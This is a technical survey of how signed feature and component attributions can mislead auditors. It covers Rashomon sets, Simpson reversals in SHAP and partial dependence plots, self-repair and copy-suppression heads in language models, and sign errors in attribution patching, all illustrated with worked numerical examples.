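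Some of the sets of models are narrower than the word "consensus" suggests. In the income example, Laberge and colleagues considered random forests, which average many decision trees. Each forest used at least 798 of the same 1,000 trees, so any two shared at least 596, and it isn't surprising that they often agree. For one woman with a low predicted income, every forest gave gender a score close to zero, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relied on gender. That argument goes too far, because the data also include a relationship field with values such as "husband" and "wife", and a forest could use gender through that field while giving almost no weight to the gender field itself.

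Their analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, compared a 22-year-old Black defendant who had no prior offences and a score of 6 with a 54-year-old white defendant who had three priors and a score of 3. They had no access to COMPAS itself, so they fitted their own models to its scores. The best model gave race a positive contribution to the difference, but models with up to 2% more loss could give it a negative one. In all of these models, the younger defendant's age made the largest contribution, and it was positive. The consensus rule would therefore report age to an overseer and leave out race, even though race may have contributed to the difference.

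That is a sensible summary of what we can learn from the scores about an unknown model. As Laberge and colleagues say, it doesn't establish how COMPAS treats race, because COMPAS uses 137 factors and their models use seven. An overseer with access to COMPAS should examine it directly. If the deployed model penalised defendants for being Black, the existence of equally accurate models that didn't would show that the developer could have avoided the penalty with little loss of accuracy, so it would be no defence.

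*But Are You Sure?* (Marx et al., 2022) constructs a set of explanations that contains, with high probability, the explanation of the unknown process that generated the data. This suits a scientist who wants to learn about borrowers in general, but a rejected applicant needs to know about the model that rejected them. An auditor of that decision needs the saved model, its exact baseline and the sign it gives, even if most retrained models would give the opposite sign.

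The spread across retrained models also lets a bank choose which explanations to show the auditor. A bank that has trained 1,224 models could pick, from the best 36, the one with the most presentable explanations, and the auditor could not tell from the accuracy figures. The signs would be faithful to the chosen model, so the auditor would need to see the attributions of the rejected models to detect the selection.

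## Simpson reversals and averages over many cases

Retraining a model on more data of the same kind can't remove a Simpson reversal, because the reversal comes from pooling different groups of cases rather than from chance. The standard example compares open surgery for kidney stones (treatment A) with a less invasive operation through a small puncture (treatment B).

| Stones | Successes with A | Successes with B |
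|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the patients who received A had them, compared with less than a quarter of those who received B.

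Let $a_g$ and $b_g$ be the two treatments' success rates for stones of size $g$, and let $w^A_g$ and $w^B_g$ be the shares of each treatment's patients with stones of that size. The overall difference between A and B is then

$$\sum_g w^A_g\,(a_g - b_g) \;+\; \sum_g (w^A_g - w^B_g)\,b_g \;=\; 0.048 - 0.094 \;=\; -0.046.$$

The first sum averages A's advantage within each group, and the second reflects the different mix of patients under each treatment. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits Blyth (1972) with tracing the reversal to these unequal weights. With equal weights the second sum is zero, so the overall difference can't have the opposite sign from the difference in both groups. A reversal also requires success rates to differ enough between groups. Here B's success rate for small stones (87%) was higher than A's for large stones (73%). If A's worst rate had been higher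 than B's best, no mix of patients could have put B ahead.

### Which comparison to use

Stone size came before the treatment, and it affected both the doctors' choice and the chance of success. So anyone who wants to know which treatment works better should compare patients with stones of the same size. *Causal Confirmation Measures* combines each treatment's success rates for the two sizes, weighting them by the share of each size among all 700 patients. The combined success rates are 83% for A and 78% for B.

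The same numbers could support the opposite choice if they came from a randomised trial of two drugs, and the rows recorded low or high blood pressure a week after treatment instead of small or large stones. Three quarters of the patients on drug A would then have high blood pressure after treatment, and this would be part of the drug's effect. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would hide that harm, so the overall comparison, which favours B, would be the right one.

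The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) makes this point with birth control pills, which promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Anyone who wants the pills' total effect shouldn't hold pregnancy fixed. No statistical test on the three variables can separate this case from the kidney-stone case, because either causal structure can produce the same data. The analyst has to know whether the grouping variable influences the treatment or results from it. (Holding a common effect of two variables fixed can even create an association, as in the breakfast example.)

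Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that causal reasoning of this kind resolves the paradox. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, hold the minority view that even with the same data and context, either table can be the right one, depending on the question. For example, a hospital predicting how many of next year's open operations will succeed should use 78%, provided doctors keep choosing treatments the same way. I think both views are right about different quantities, since the hospital needs to know how often the treatment and success occur together in the data, while the patient needs to know how the treatment affects the chance of success.

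Sometimes nobody knows the causal structure. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, consider an unobserved common cause that fully explains why the grouping variable is related to the treatment and the outcome. They prove that if all the variables are binary, holding this cause fixed gives the same direction as the comparison within groups. The result fails if the cause has three or more values, which an analyst can seldom rule out when the cause is unobserved.

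### How often reversals happen

Pavlides and Perlman (2009) estimated how often reversals occur in random tables. A table with two treatments, two outcomes and two groups has eight probabilities that add up to 1. If every set of eight is equally likely, the chance of a reversal is exactly 1/60, or about 1.7%. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 contingency tables* (2018) credits the proof of this result to Hadjicostas.

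The rate of reversals depends on how the random tables are drawn. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to lopsided tables, raises it to 2.7%. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan prefer a distribution that favours lopsided tables even more, and found a rate of 4.3% in ten million simulated tables. Under all three assumptions, the association has the same direction in both groups only half the time. So if an overseer knows that the groups agree, the chance that the pooled data show the opposite direction is twice as high, between 3.3% and 8.6%.

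*In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) found a much lower rate in real data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Downey paired 119 opinion questions with each other and split the respondents by 12 demographic variables. Of about 83,500 combinations that ran without errors, 19 were reversals, or about 1 in 4,400. Most of these were noise in weak relationships, but one, involving prayer and gun control, probably wasn't. Among men and among women, those who pray more are less likely to support a gun law. In the whole sample, those who pray more are more likely to support it, because women pray more than men and support the law more.

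Downey was surprised not to find more reversals. Downey reasoned that if the variables were unrelated, the trends in all three groups of a three-way split would oppose the overall trend one time in eight. At close to that rate, the search would have found thousands of reversals. But the calculation treats the overall trend as independent of the group trends, when it is largely an average of them. The overall trend opposes all the group trends only when the mix of groups changes enough along the horizontal axis.

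Searches also differ in what they count. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) reports several reversals in data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but its algorithm doesn't require every subgroup to oppose the overall trend. It gives each subgroup's trend a sign, or zero if the trend isn't statistically significant, and compares the average of these values with the sign of the overall trend. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20% to 48% of the reversals in its real datasets were redundant, for instance because two columns divided the records in the same way.

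Even if a reversal is unlikely in any one grouping, an auditor who can group cases in many ways can still find one. If each grouping has a 1/60 chance of a reversal, 50 independent groupings would produce at least one 57% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because groupings of real people overlap and so aren't independent.

### When the model lacks the grouping variable

A network trained to predict success from the treatment alone would learn the overall rates, 78% for open surgery and 83% for the other operation, and so a negative sign for open surgery, however well the training went. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyzes the same data using regression. In absolute value, the correlation is 0.06 between success and treatment, 0.20 between success and stone size, and 0.52 between treatment and stone size. Since $0.52 \times 0.20$ is more than 0.06,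 adding stone size changes the coefficient for open surgery from −0.046 to +0.054, by the same arithmetic as for income and card spending.

The table shows the SHAP score of open surgery for a patient who had it. The larger model outputs the four success rates in the first table.

| Model's inputs | SHAP version | Small stone | Large stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | either | −0.023 | −0.023 |
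| Treatment and stone size | interventional | +0.031 | +0.025 |
| Treatment and stone size | conditional | +0.013 | −0.006 |

The smaller model's scores describe that model correctly but have the wrong sign for the surgery's effect on a patient. Including stone size corrects the model, and interventional SHAP then gives the right sign. Conditional SHAP still gives open surgery a negative score for a large stone, although the model's output is higher with open surgery for stones of either size. When conditional SHAP reveals the treatment first, open surgery makes a large stone more likely, and the expected output falls from 0.803 to 0.780. When it reveals the treatment after the stone size, the expected output rises only from 0.720 to 0.730. The average of these two changes is negative, so the pooled comparison can affect the attribution even when the model has learned the right sign.

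A model without the grouping variable may still infer it from other inputs. Suppose the developer has no data on stone size but does have data on a symptom that indicates it, with random errors. In a linear model, the coefficient for open surgery stays negative until the symptom identifies the size correctly in about 87% of patients. Even a fairly good proxy may therefore fail to correct the sign.

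Developers sometimes deliberately leave out a grouping variable. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes data on a job-training programme. Participants earned less than non-participants overall, but they earned more both among Black people and among everyone else. Black people were more likely to join and had lower incomes on average. If a developer removed ethnicity to avoid discrimination, a model that predicts earnings could learn a negative sign for training. An overseer who read this as the programme's effect might recommend closing a programme that helped both groups.

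### Plots that pool cases

A reversal can also appear in a marginal plot of a model that includes the grouping variable and uses it correctly. For the larger kidney-stone model, the average output is 78% among patients who had open surgery and 83% among those who had the other operation, because the two sets of patients still differ in stone size.

Alipourfard and colleagues derive the general formula for a continuous feature $x$. Written for separate groups $g$, with the model's output $f$ in place of the outcome, it is

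$$\frac{d}{dx}\mathbb{E}[f \mid x] = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\mathbb{E}[f \mid x, g] + \sum_g \mathbb{E}[f \mid x, g]\,\frac{d}{dx}P(g \mid x).$$

The left side is the slope of the marginal plot. The first sum is the average slope within the groups, and the second is the effect of the changing mix. The plot can slope in the opposite direction to every group only if the mix changes with $x$ and the output differs between groups. Alipourfard and colleagues cite a study which found that Reddit comments became shorter over time overall but longer among users who had joined in the same year. Users who joined earlier wrote longer comments and made up a shrinking share of the total.

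A partial dependence plot sets the feature to the same value in every case and averages the model's outputs, so the mix of cases doesn't change with the feature. For the larger kidney-stone model, it gives 83% for open surgery and 78% for the other operation, which match the reweighted rates. However, the average may include unrealistic cases, such as a stone treated with an operation that no doctor would choose for it.

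Trends in attribution plots can reverse too. A SHAP summary plot has one dot per case, positioned by the feature's score and coloured by its value, and readers check whether high values receive high scores. A dependence plot shows the score against the value. Suppose each unit of debt lowers a loan model's output by 4 for self-employed applicants and by 1 for employees. The scores below are gradient times input, which here equals the contribution relative to having no debt.

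| Applicant | Debt | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1 | −4 |
| Self-employed | 2 | −8 |
| Employee | 3 | −3 |
| Employee | 4 | −4 |

Within each group, more debt means a lower score. But the best-fitting line through all four cases rises by 0.5 per unit of debt, so an overseer could conclude that the model penalises large debts less than small ones. Colouring the dots by employment would reveal the two falling trends, if the overseer thought to try it.

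This example depends on an interaction between debt and employment. In a model without interactions, an interventional SHAP score depends only on the feature's own value, so the dots from every group lie on a single curve. If that curve falls throughout, the pooled plot does too.

### Why an average of attributions can't reverse

All four scores for debt are negative, and so is their average, −4.75. This holds in general. Let group $g$ contain a share $p_g$ of the cases and have an average score $\bar\phi_g$. The average over all cases is

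$$\bar\phi = \sum_g p_g\,\bar\phi_g.$$

The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so if every group average is positive, the overall average is positive too. Changing the shares can change the size of the overall average but not its sign. The kidney-stone comparison could reverse because it subtracts one weighted average from another with different weights, while an average of attributions has only one set of weights. The same argument applies to experiments that switch off part of a network and average the change in output, as long as they compare the outputs with and without that part on the same case.

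The protection disappears when an overseer compares averages from two different sets of cases. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two data centres. One raised its success rate from 40 of 50 requests to 45 of 50, and the other from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100, yet the overall rate fell from 71% to 67% because the weaker centre handled a larger share of the requests. A feature's average attribution could fall from one month to the next for the same reason, even if it rose for every type of applicant. The paper uses Shapley values, the rule behind SHAP, to divide such a change among the groups and the counts that make up the rate. It attributes changes in a summary statistic, not a model's individual predictions.

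Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, studied measures of language-model performance that divide one total by another. They note that such a ratio equals the plain average of the per-case ratios if the denominator is the same in every case, but not in general. When the ratio is a feature's share of a difference in output, pooling cases can even reverse its sign. Suppose a feature contributes +1 to an output that is 2 above its baseline, and −3 to another output that is 1 below. Its share is positive in both cases, at 50% and 300%. But its total contribution is −2 and the total difference is +1, so the pooled share is −200%.

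### Mixed signs behind one average

An average can still hide effects with opposite signs. If a feature raises the output by one unit in 70% of cases and lowers it by one unit in the other 30%, its average effect is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ units. A feature that raised the output by 0.4 units in every case would have the same average, so an overseer who saw only the average couldn't tell that the first feature sometimes lowers the output.

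The average effect of a feature can have the opposite sign from its effect in most cases. If the feature raises the output by 1 in 70% of cases and lowers it by 3 in the rest, the average is −0.2. Adding more cases would make this figure more precise but wouldn't reveal that the sign differs between cases. A similar cancellation can occur within a single case, in a gradient estimate.

An overseer can check for cancellation by dividing the absolute value of the average score by the average of the scores' absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all the signs agree and 0 if the scores cancel completely. In the example with equal effects, it is 0.4, so $(1 - 0.4)/2 = 30\%$ of cases have the less common sign. With unequal effects, the ratio doesn't give that share, so the overseer should also ask for the percentage of cases with each sign.

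Mixed signs differ from a Simpson reversal, although Teng and Lin use that name for both. When attributions with mixed signs cancel in an average, some cases still have the same sign as the average, unless the average is zero. In a full reversal, the pooled sign is wrong for every group.

### Looking for groups with opposite effects

Teng and Lin's De-paradox Tree looks for both problems by repeatedly splitting the data. Some splits make treated and untreated people more similar, which reduces the influence of a changing mix. Other splits separate people whom the treatment helps from those it harms. In a test with two subgroups planted in the data, the method found both and chose the correct variable at all five splits. The comparison method chose wrong variables two or three times and missed the subgroups. Teng and Lin assume that the analyst offers only causally suitable variables, since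 splitting on a common effect could introduce bias.

De-paradox Tree and the search by Alipourfard and colleagues look for Simpson reversals in data, not in a network's attributions. Nobody appears to have directly counted how often these reversals occur in neural-network attributions. The rates for random tables and survey questions can't be used as an estimate, because they don't reflect which variables developers leave out or how well a network can infer them from the remaining inputs.

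Researchers could test this directly by training networks with and without a grouping variable and counting the features whose local effects change sign in every group. Retraining alone can flip signs, so they would need several networks of each kind. They would also need enough cases in each group, since most of the reversals in Downey's search were noise.

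## Direct contributions and removal effects in language models

Researchers also give signed scores to the components inside a network. In a language model, the sign usually shows whether a component pushed a particular answer up or down. Researchers can instead remove the component and see how the answer changes. The two measurements can have opposite signs even when both are correct, because the rest of the network responds to the removal.

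### The running sum and what each head adds to it

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. At each position, it builds up a vector, a list of numbers, by adding the outputs of its components layer after layer. The main components are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight, which is called attending to it, and copies information from the positions with the most weight. An MLP layer consists of neurons and works on one position at a time.

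At the end, the model rescales the running sum to a standard size and computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit. A token's logit is the product of the final sum with a vector $u$ that belongs to that token, so it splits into one term per component, apart from a constant. If a head wrote the vector $v$, its direct contribution to the lead of answer A over answer B is

$$s = v \cdot (u_A - u_B),$$

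with the rescaling held at its original value. This calculation is known as direct logit attribution. Like gradient times input, it measures a contribution against a baseline of zero, here a head that writes nothing.

Ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, its average output or its output on unrelated text, and reruns the rest of the network. The result includes both the loss of the head's direct contribution and everything later components do differently.

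Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that directly contributes +0.5 to the correct answer's score. Removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, because later parts of the network make up the other 0.3. They call this self-repair and define it as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct contribution, here $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

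| Compensation | Change in the answer's score on removal | What the removal suggests about the head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | It helps the answer |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | It helps a little |
| 0.5 | 0 | It does nothing |
| 0.7 | +0.2 | It harms the answer |

Once the compensation exceeds 0.5, an overseer would infer opposite signs for the head's influence from its direct contribution and from its removal effect. Both measurements are still accurate. The direct contribution is the part of the score that came straight from the head, and the removal effect is how much the score would change if the overseer deleted the head.

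The same compensation of 0.3 can arise in two ways. A later component may write −0.3 in response to the head and stop when the head is gone, or a backup component may write nothing while the head is active and +0.3 once it is missing. Ablating the head gives −0.2 in both cases. But in the intact model, the head and the later component together add only 0.2 to the answer in the first case, while the head adds the full 0.5 in the second.

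### Negative heads

Some attention heads mostly lower the scores of particular tokens. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

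Earlier studies had described such heads as favouring the wrong answer because they tested the heads on a task where the right answer is always a repeated word. In a sentence like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", the model should copy "Ann" from earlier in the text, so suppressing the copy always lowers the correct answer's score.

A head can lower the correct answer's score in most cases and still improve the model. Suppose earlier heads give a repeated word a lead of 3 over the only alternative, and the repeated word is right 88% of the time. A lead of 3 corresponds to 95% confidence, which is too high. A negative head that subtracts 1 from the lead lowers confidence to 88% and reduces the average loss, the penalty that training minimises, from 0.41 to 0.37. Yet its direct contribution to the correct answer is negative in the 88% of cases where the repeated word is right.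 McDougall and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, where removing a negative head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, though they caution that better calibration may be a side effect of the head's real function.

Negative heads also produce self-repair. McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name in the "Ann and Tom" task and measured how much every later component's direct contribution rose. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise, because they had less copying to suppress. Backup heads also contributed, but for a different reason. They attend less to a name when earlier heads are copying it, and more when those heads are gone. The 39% comes from one narrow task in one small model, so it isn't an estimate for language models in general.

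Later work supports the view that negative heads can be useful. McDougall and colleagues had suggested checking whether these heads form in response to copying during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) ran this check on a similar name task and found a harmful copying effect by training step 1,800 and a reliable suppressing effect only at step 6,000. In the trained model, replacing the output of the suppressing heads made the answers worse. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads that rule out illegal moves in a model that fills a grid with digits. These heads contribute negatively to digits already present in a column or box.

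### Self-repair outside one task

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest and replaced its output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the self-repair exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing a head that pushed towards the correct answer raised that answer's score. For some heads in the Pythia-410M model, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removal.

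Part of the compensation requires no later component at all. If removing a head makes the running sum smaller, the final rescaling magnifies what remains. Let $L$ be the answer's original score, $s$ the head's direct contribution and $k$ the extra magnification. Then the score changes by

$$k(L - s) - L.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $k = 1.02$, the change is −0.47 for an original score of 2, −0.21 for a score of 15 and +0.09 for a score of 30. A magnification of 2% can therefore reproduce the example above or reverse the sign, depending on the original score, which mostly comes from other components. Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could compensate. The rescaling multiplies every answer's score by the same factor, so it can't by itself change which answer comes first.

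They say the rescaling explains possibly 30% of self-repair. To get this figure, they compared the rescaling's effect with the head's direct contribution rather than with the total self-repair, and counted negative values as zero, which raises the average. They describe the figure as a rough indication.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one: components that appear to compensate were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. Instead of deleting the neurons that carried the verdict, they varied the signal's strength $\lambda$ from 1 (the original) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed), and fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

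$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal strongly enough, one neuron's contribution to the correct verdict in Gemma, a Google model, changed from −2.1 to +3.9. The sign of a component's contribution can therefore depend on what other components are doing.

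The straight lines are good evidence against components that switch on only after a failure, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism. With $\mathrm{own} = 0.3$ and $\gamma = -0.3$, a component contributes nothing in the intact model and +0.3 when the signal is gone, just like a backup head. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Ann and Tom" task fitted the law, all with negative slopes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that copy suppression and backup behave differently. In Pythia-410M, cutting the direct connection from the removed heads to later ones raised the contributions of copy-suppression heads but didn't reproduce the response of backup heads.

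The idea of a dose also explains why different ablations can give opposite signs. Suppose a neuron that favours the answer "true" has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. On the false statement, setting the activation to 0 makes the correct answer "false" more likely, so the neuron seems harmful. Setting it to the average of 2 makes "false" less likely, so the neuron seems helpful. Direct logit attribution gives the same sign as setting the activation to 0 because it also compares the neuron with zero. An overseer who cares how the neuron helps the model distinguish true from false statements should prefer the comparison with the average.

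### Direct scores beside interventions

Two studies from 2026 compare direct contributions with the results of interventions, with quite different outcomes. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The models sometimes write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, midway through an otherwise correct calculation. For each error, Agarwal and colleagues measured the wrong symbol's lead over the right one. A positive direct contribution below therefore favours the error, and a negative change means that removing an attention head weakened the error.

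| Head | Task | Direct contribution | Change in the lead on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, layer 36, head 33 | determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 when repeated |
| Phi, layer 36, head 33 | integrals | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 when repeated |
| Gemma, layer 60, head 4 | integrals | −0.01 | +1.36, then +0.51 on new cases |
| Gemma, layer 60, head 5 | integrals | about 0 | −1.01, then −0.45 on new cases |
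| Qwen, layer 77, head 44 | determinants | +0.36 | −0.17 |

The Phi head had the largest direct contribution of any head in the study, 2.89, but removing it had almost no effect. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since about fifteen late layers write the same symbol, and to the symbol's very large lead, with a median of 17.8. Both would explain why the answer stays the same, but not why the lead hardly falls, because removing one of fifteen independent contributions should still subtract that contribution. Something must have offset at least 2.4 of the 2.89. To do this alone, the final rescaling would have to magnify the remaining sum by nearly 20%, so later components probably changed too.

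The two Gemma heads show the opposite failure. They write almost nothing directly towards either symbol, but they affect later MLP layers that do. Removing head 4 strengthened the error, so the head had been reducing it. An overseer could not have learned this from the head's direct contribution of −0.01.

Removing the Qwen head corrected none of 147 errors. This is weak evidence of compensation, because the wrong symbol led by 5.19 on average and the head's direct contribution was only 0.36. Even without compensation, removing the head would have corrected few errors, if any. The removal also reduced the lead by 0.17, which is more informative because it suggests that later components compensated for about half of the head's direct contribution. However, the 0.17 and 0.36 figures come from different sets of problems.

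Agarwal and colleagues removed the fifteen MLP layers in Phi with the highest direct scores for the wrong symbol. The wrong symbol's lead fell by 1.34 on determinants, as the scores suggested, but rose by 2.23 on integrals, a full reversal. An overseer who removed these layers to correct the integral errors would have strengthened the model's preference for the wrong symbol. Removing so many layers is a drastic intervention, and the reversal may partly reflect a network operating far outside its normal conditions.

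Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found much closer agreement. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the balance of letters shifted the model's preference between two arbitrary words. For each of four ways of ordering the letters, they sampled 500 sets of attention heads and added up the direct contributions of the heads in each set to this shift. These totals correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the set. They correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of activation patching, which here replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other balance.

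The design probably helps explain the agreement. Li and colleagues compared two prompts, so any direct contribution shared by both cancelled out. They also tested sets of heads, in which some individual errors can offset each other. As they point out, a correlation doesn't limit the size of the errors, and later nonlinear computation can make a head's direct contribution differ from its intervention effect. Correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 would correspond to matching signs in about 82% to 87% of sets, by the rough conversion used for the climate maps.

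Other results show why neither measurement can replace the other. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports heads that made large direct contributions to the correct answer but could be removed without making the answers worse. These contributions came from parts of the text that didn't contain the relevant fact. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads in each model that most strongly continued repeated sequences. This eliminated 63.7% of the benefit of repetition in one model but only 3.6% in GPT-2-large. In GPT-2-large, other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, or other heads may already have been doing the same work.

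An ablation can also fail because of a coding error. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural implementation that zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. The code appears to remove one head but removes part of every head's contribution, so comparing the result with that head's direct contribution would be meaningless.

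### How far the likeness to suppressor variables goes

Negative heads, like suppressor variables, can be useful despite their minus sign. Age corrects a blood pressure reading, and a negative head corrects excess confidence in a copied word, so deleting either because of its sign would make predictions worse.

A negative head and a regression coefficient respond differently when another part of the model is removed. If a bank deletes income from a fitted regression, the coefficient for card spending stays at −0.24 until someone refits the model. A negative head takes the output of earlier heads as its input, so its negative contribution can shrink as soon as those heads are removed, without any refitting. This immediate response produces self-repair, which has no counterpart in an ordinary regression with fixed coefficients.

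The minus signs also have different origins. A suppressor's sign depends on how the inputs vary together in the data, while a negative head's tendency to suppress what it attends to is largely built into its weights. McDougall and colleagues showed this by calculating the effect of attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Whether the suppressed token is the right answer varies from case to case. Unlike a classical suppressor, a negative head responds to the model's current prediction, which is usually closely related to the outcome.

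### Negative links in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how components affect one another and the answer. Its nodes are usually learned features, and each link has a signed estimate of how much one feature raises (positive) or lowers (negative) another.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tested the signs of links between features in Qwen-2.5-7B. They built graphs for 300 conversations, using three kinds of features. They then added a small push along the source feature's direction and checked whether the target feature moved in the direction indicated by the link's sign. Across 36,000 interventions, the signs matched nearly 100% of the time on average and at least 95% of the time in every graph.

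This is the best measured agreement on signs in this area, but the test was favourable. Der and colleagues checked only the 40 links with the highest weights in each graph, and a graph of one 14-turn conversation had 10.4 million links before they simplified it. If they ranked links by signed weight instead of absolute size, the test would have included few or no negative links. They also added to the source feature instead of removing it, and measured the effect on the next feature instead of on the model's answer.

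An overseer has to multiply the signs along each path and add up the paths to find a head's total effect on the answer. In the example of the head with a direct contribution of +0.5, suppose all the compensation comes from a negative head. The first head has a positive link to the negative head, which has a negative link to the answer, and this path contributes −0.3. Adding the direct +0.5 gives a total of +0.2, which matches the effect of removal. But a graph that holds attention fixed would miss part of the path through the negative head, because heads that copy a name strengthen a negative head partly by making it attend more to that name.

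## Sign errors in gradient estimates of component effects

Measuring effects by ablation takes one run of the model per component. That is practical for the few hundred attention heads in a small model, but not for every neuron in a large one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. At a thousand runs per second, testing them all would take a month. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, but an estimate can have the opposite sign from the exact effect.

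### One gradient for every component

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in some respect, such as a name or a city. The researcher replaces a component's activation $a$ on the first prompt with its activation $a + \delta$ on the second, reruns the rest of the model and records the change in an output score $M$, such as the lead of one answer over another:

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

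Attribution patching skips the rerun and multiplies the change in activation by the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

Two forward runs supply $\delta$ for all the components, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients.

An estimate applies only to the replacement that defines $\delta$. As with ablations, setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average can have effects with opposite signs. *FlyHack* (2026) measures how much mixing up replacements reduces the accuracy of estimates in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Gradient estimates for replacing connections with their averages had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the exact effects of that replacement, while estimates for deleting the connections had a correlation of only 0.126 with the same effects.

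### How curvature reverses a sign

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the true effect into three parts:

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

This is a Taylor expansion. Let $g(t) = M(a + t\delta)$ be the score after the activation has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from $a$ to $a+\delta$. The slope at the start, $g'(0)$, is the attribution patching estimate, which would be exact if the slope never changed. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$, and $\delta^{\top}H\delta = g''(0)$ is the rate at which the slope changes at the start. If the slope kept changing at that rate, the score would change by a further $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, the curvature term. The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ is the rest of the change in the score.

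If the estimate is +0.2, the curvature term is −0.5 and there is no remainder, the true effect is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$. After a fraction $t$ of the move, the score has changed by $0.2t - 0.5t^2$, so it rises for the first fifth of the move, returns to its starting value at two fifths and then keeps falling. An overseer who saw only the estimate would conclude that the other prompt's activation favours the answer, when it counts against the answer. The gradient is correct, and the effect of a patch less than 40% as large would have had the predicted sign.

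The sign flips only if the total error, curvature term plus remainder, has the opposite sign to the estimate and a larger magnitude. With a curvature term of +0.5, the true effect would be +0.7, so the estimate would be far too small but have the right sign. Estimates near zero are the easiest to flip. Large patches are also riskier, because doubling $\delta$ doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term.

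### How often the signs match exact interventions

The most direct evidence comes from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which studied learned features in four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. Guo, Li and Chen set one feature at a time to zero and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with a gradient estimate of that change for the same prompt. They also tested a linear probe, which predicts the change from how the feature and the output vary together across prompts. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign when the true effect wasn't zero.

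| Model | Gradient estimate | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The Llama figures come from only 23 feature-task pairs. The probe's rates are below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts zero for any feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

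An error rate of 3% to 9% is low for a single sign, but at GPT-2's rate a list of 20 signs would have an 81% chance of containing at least one error if the errors were independent.

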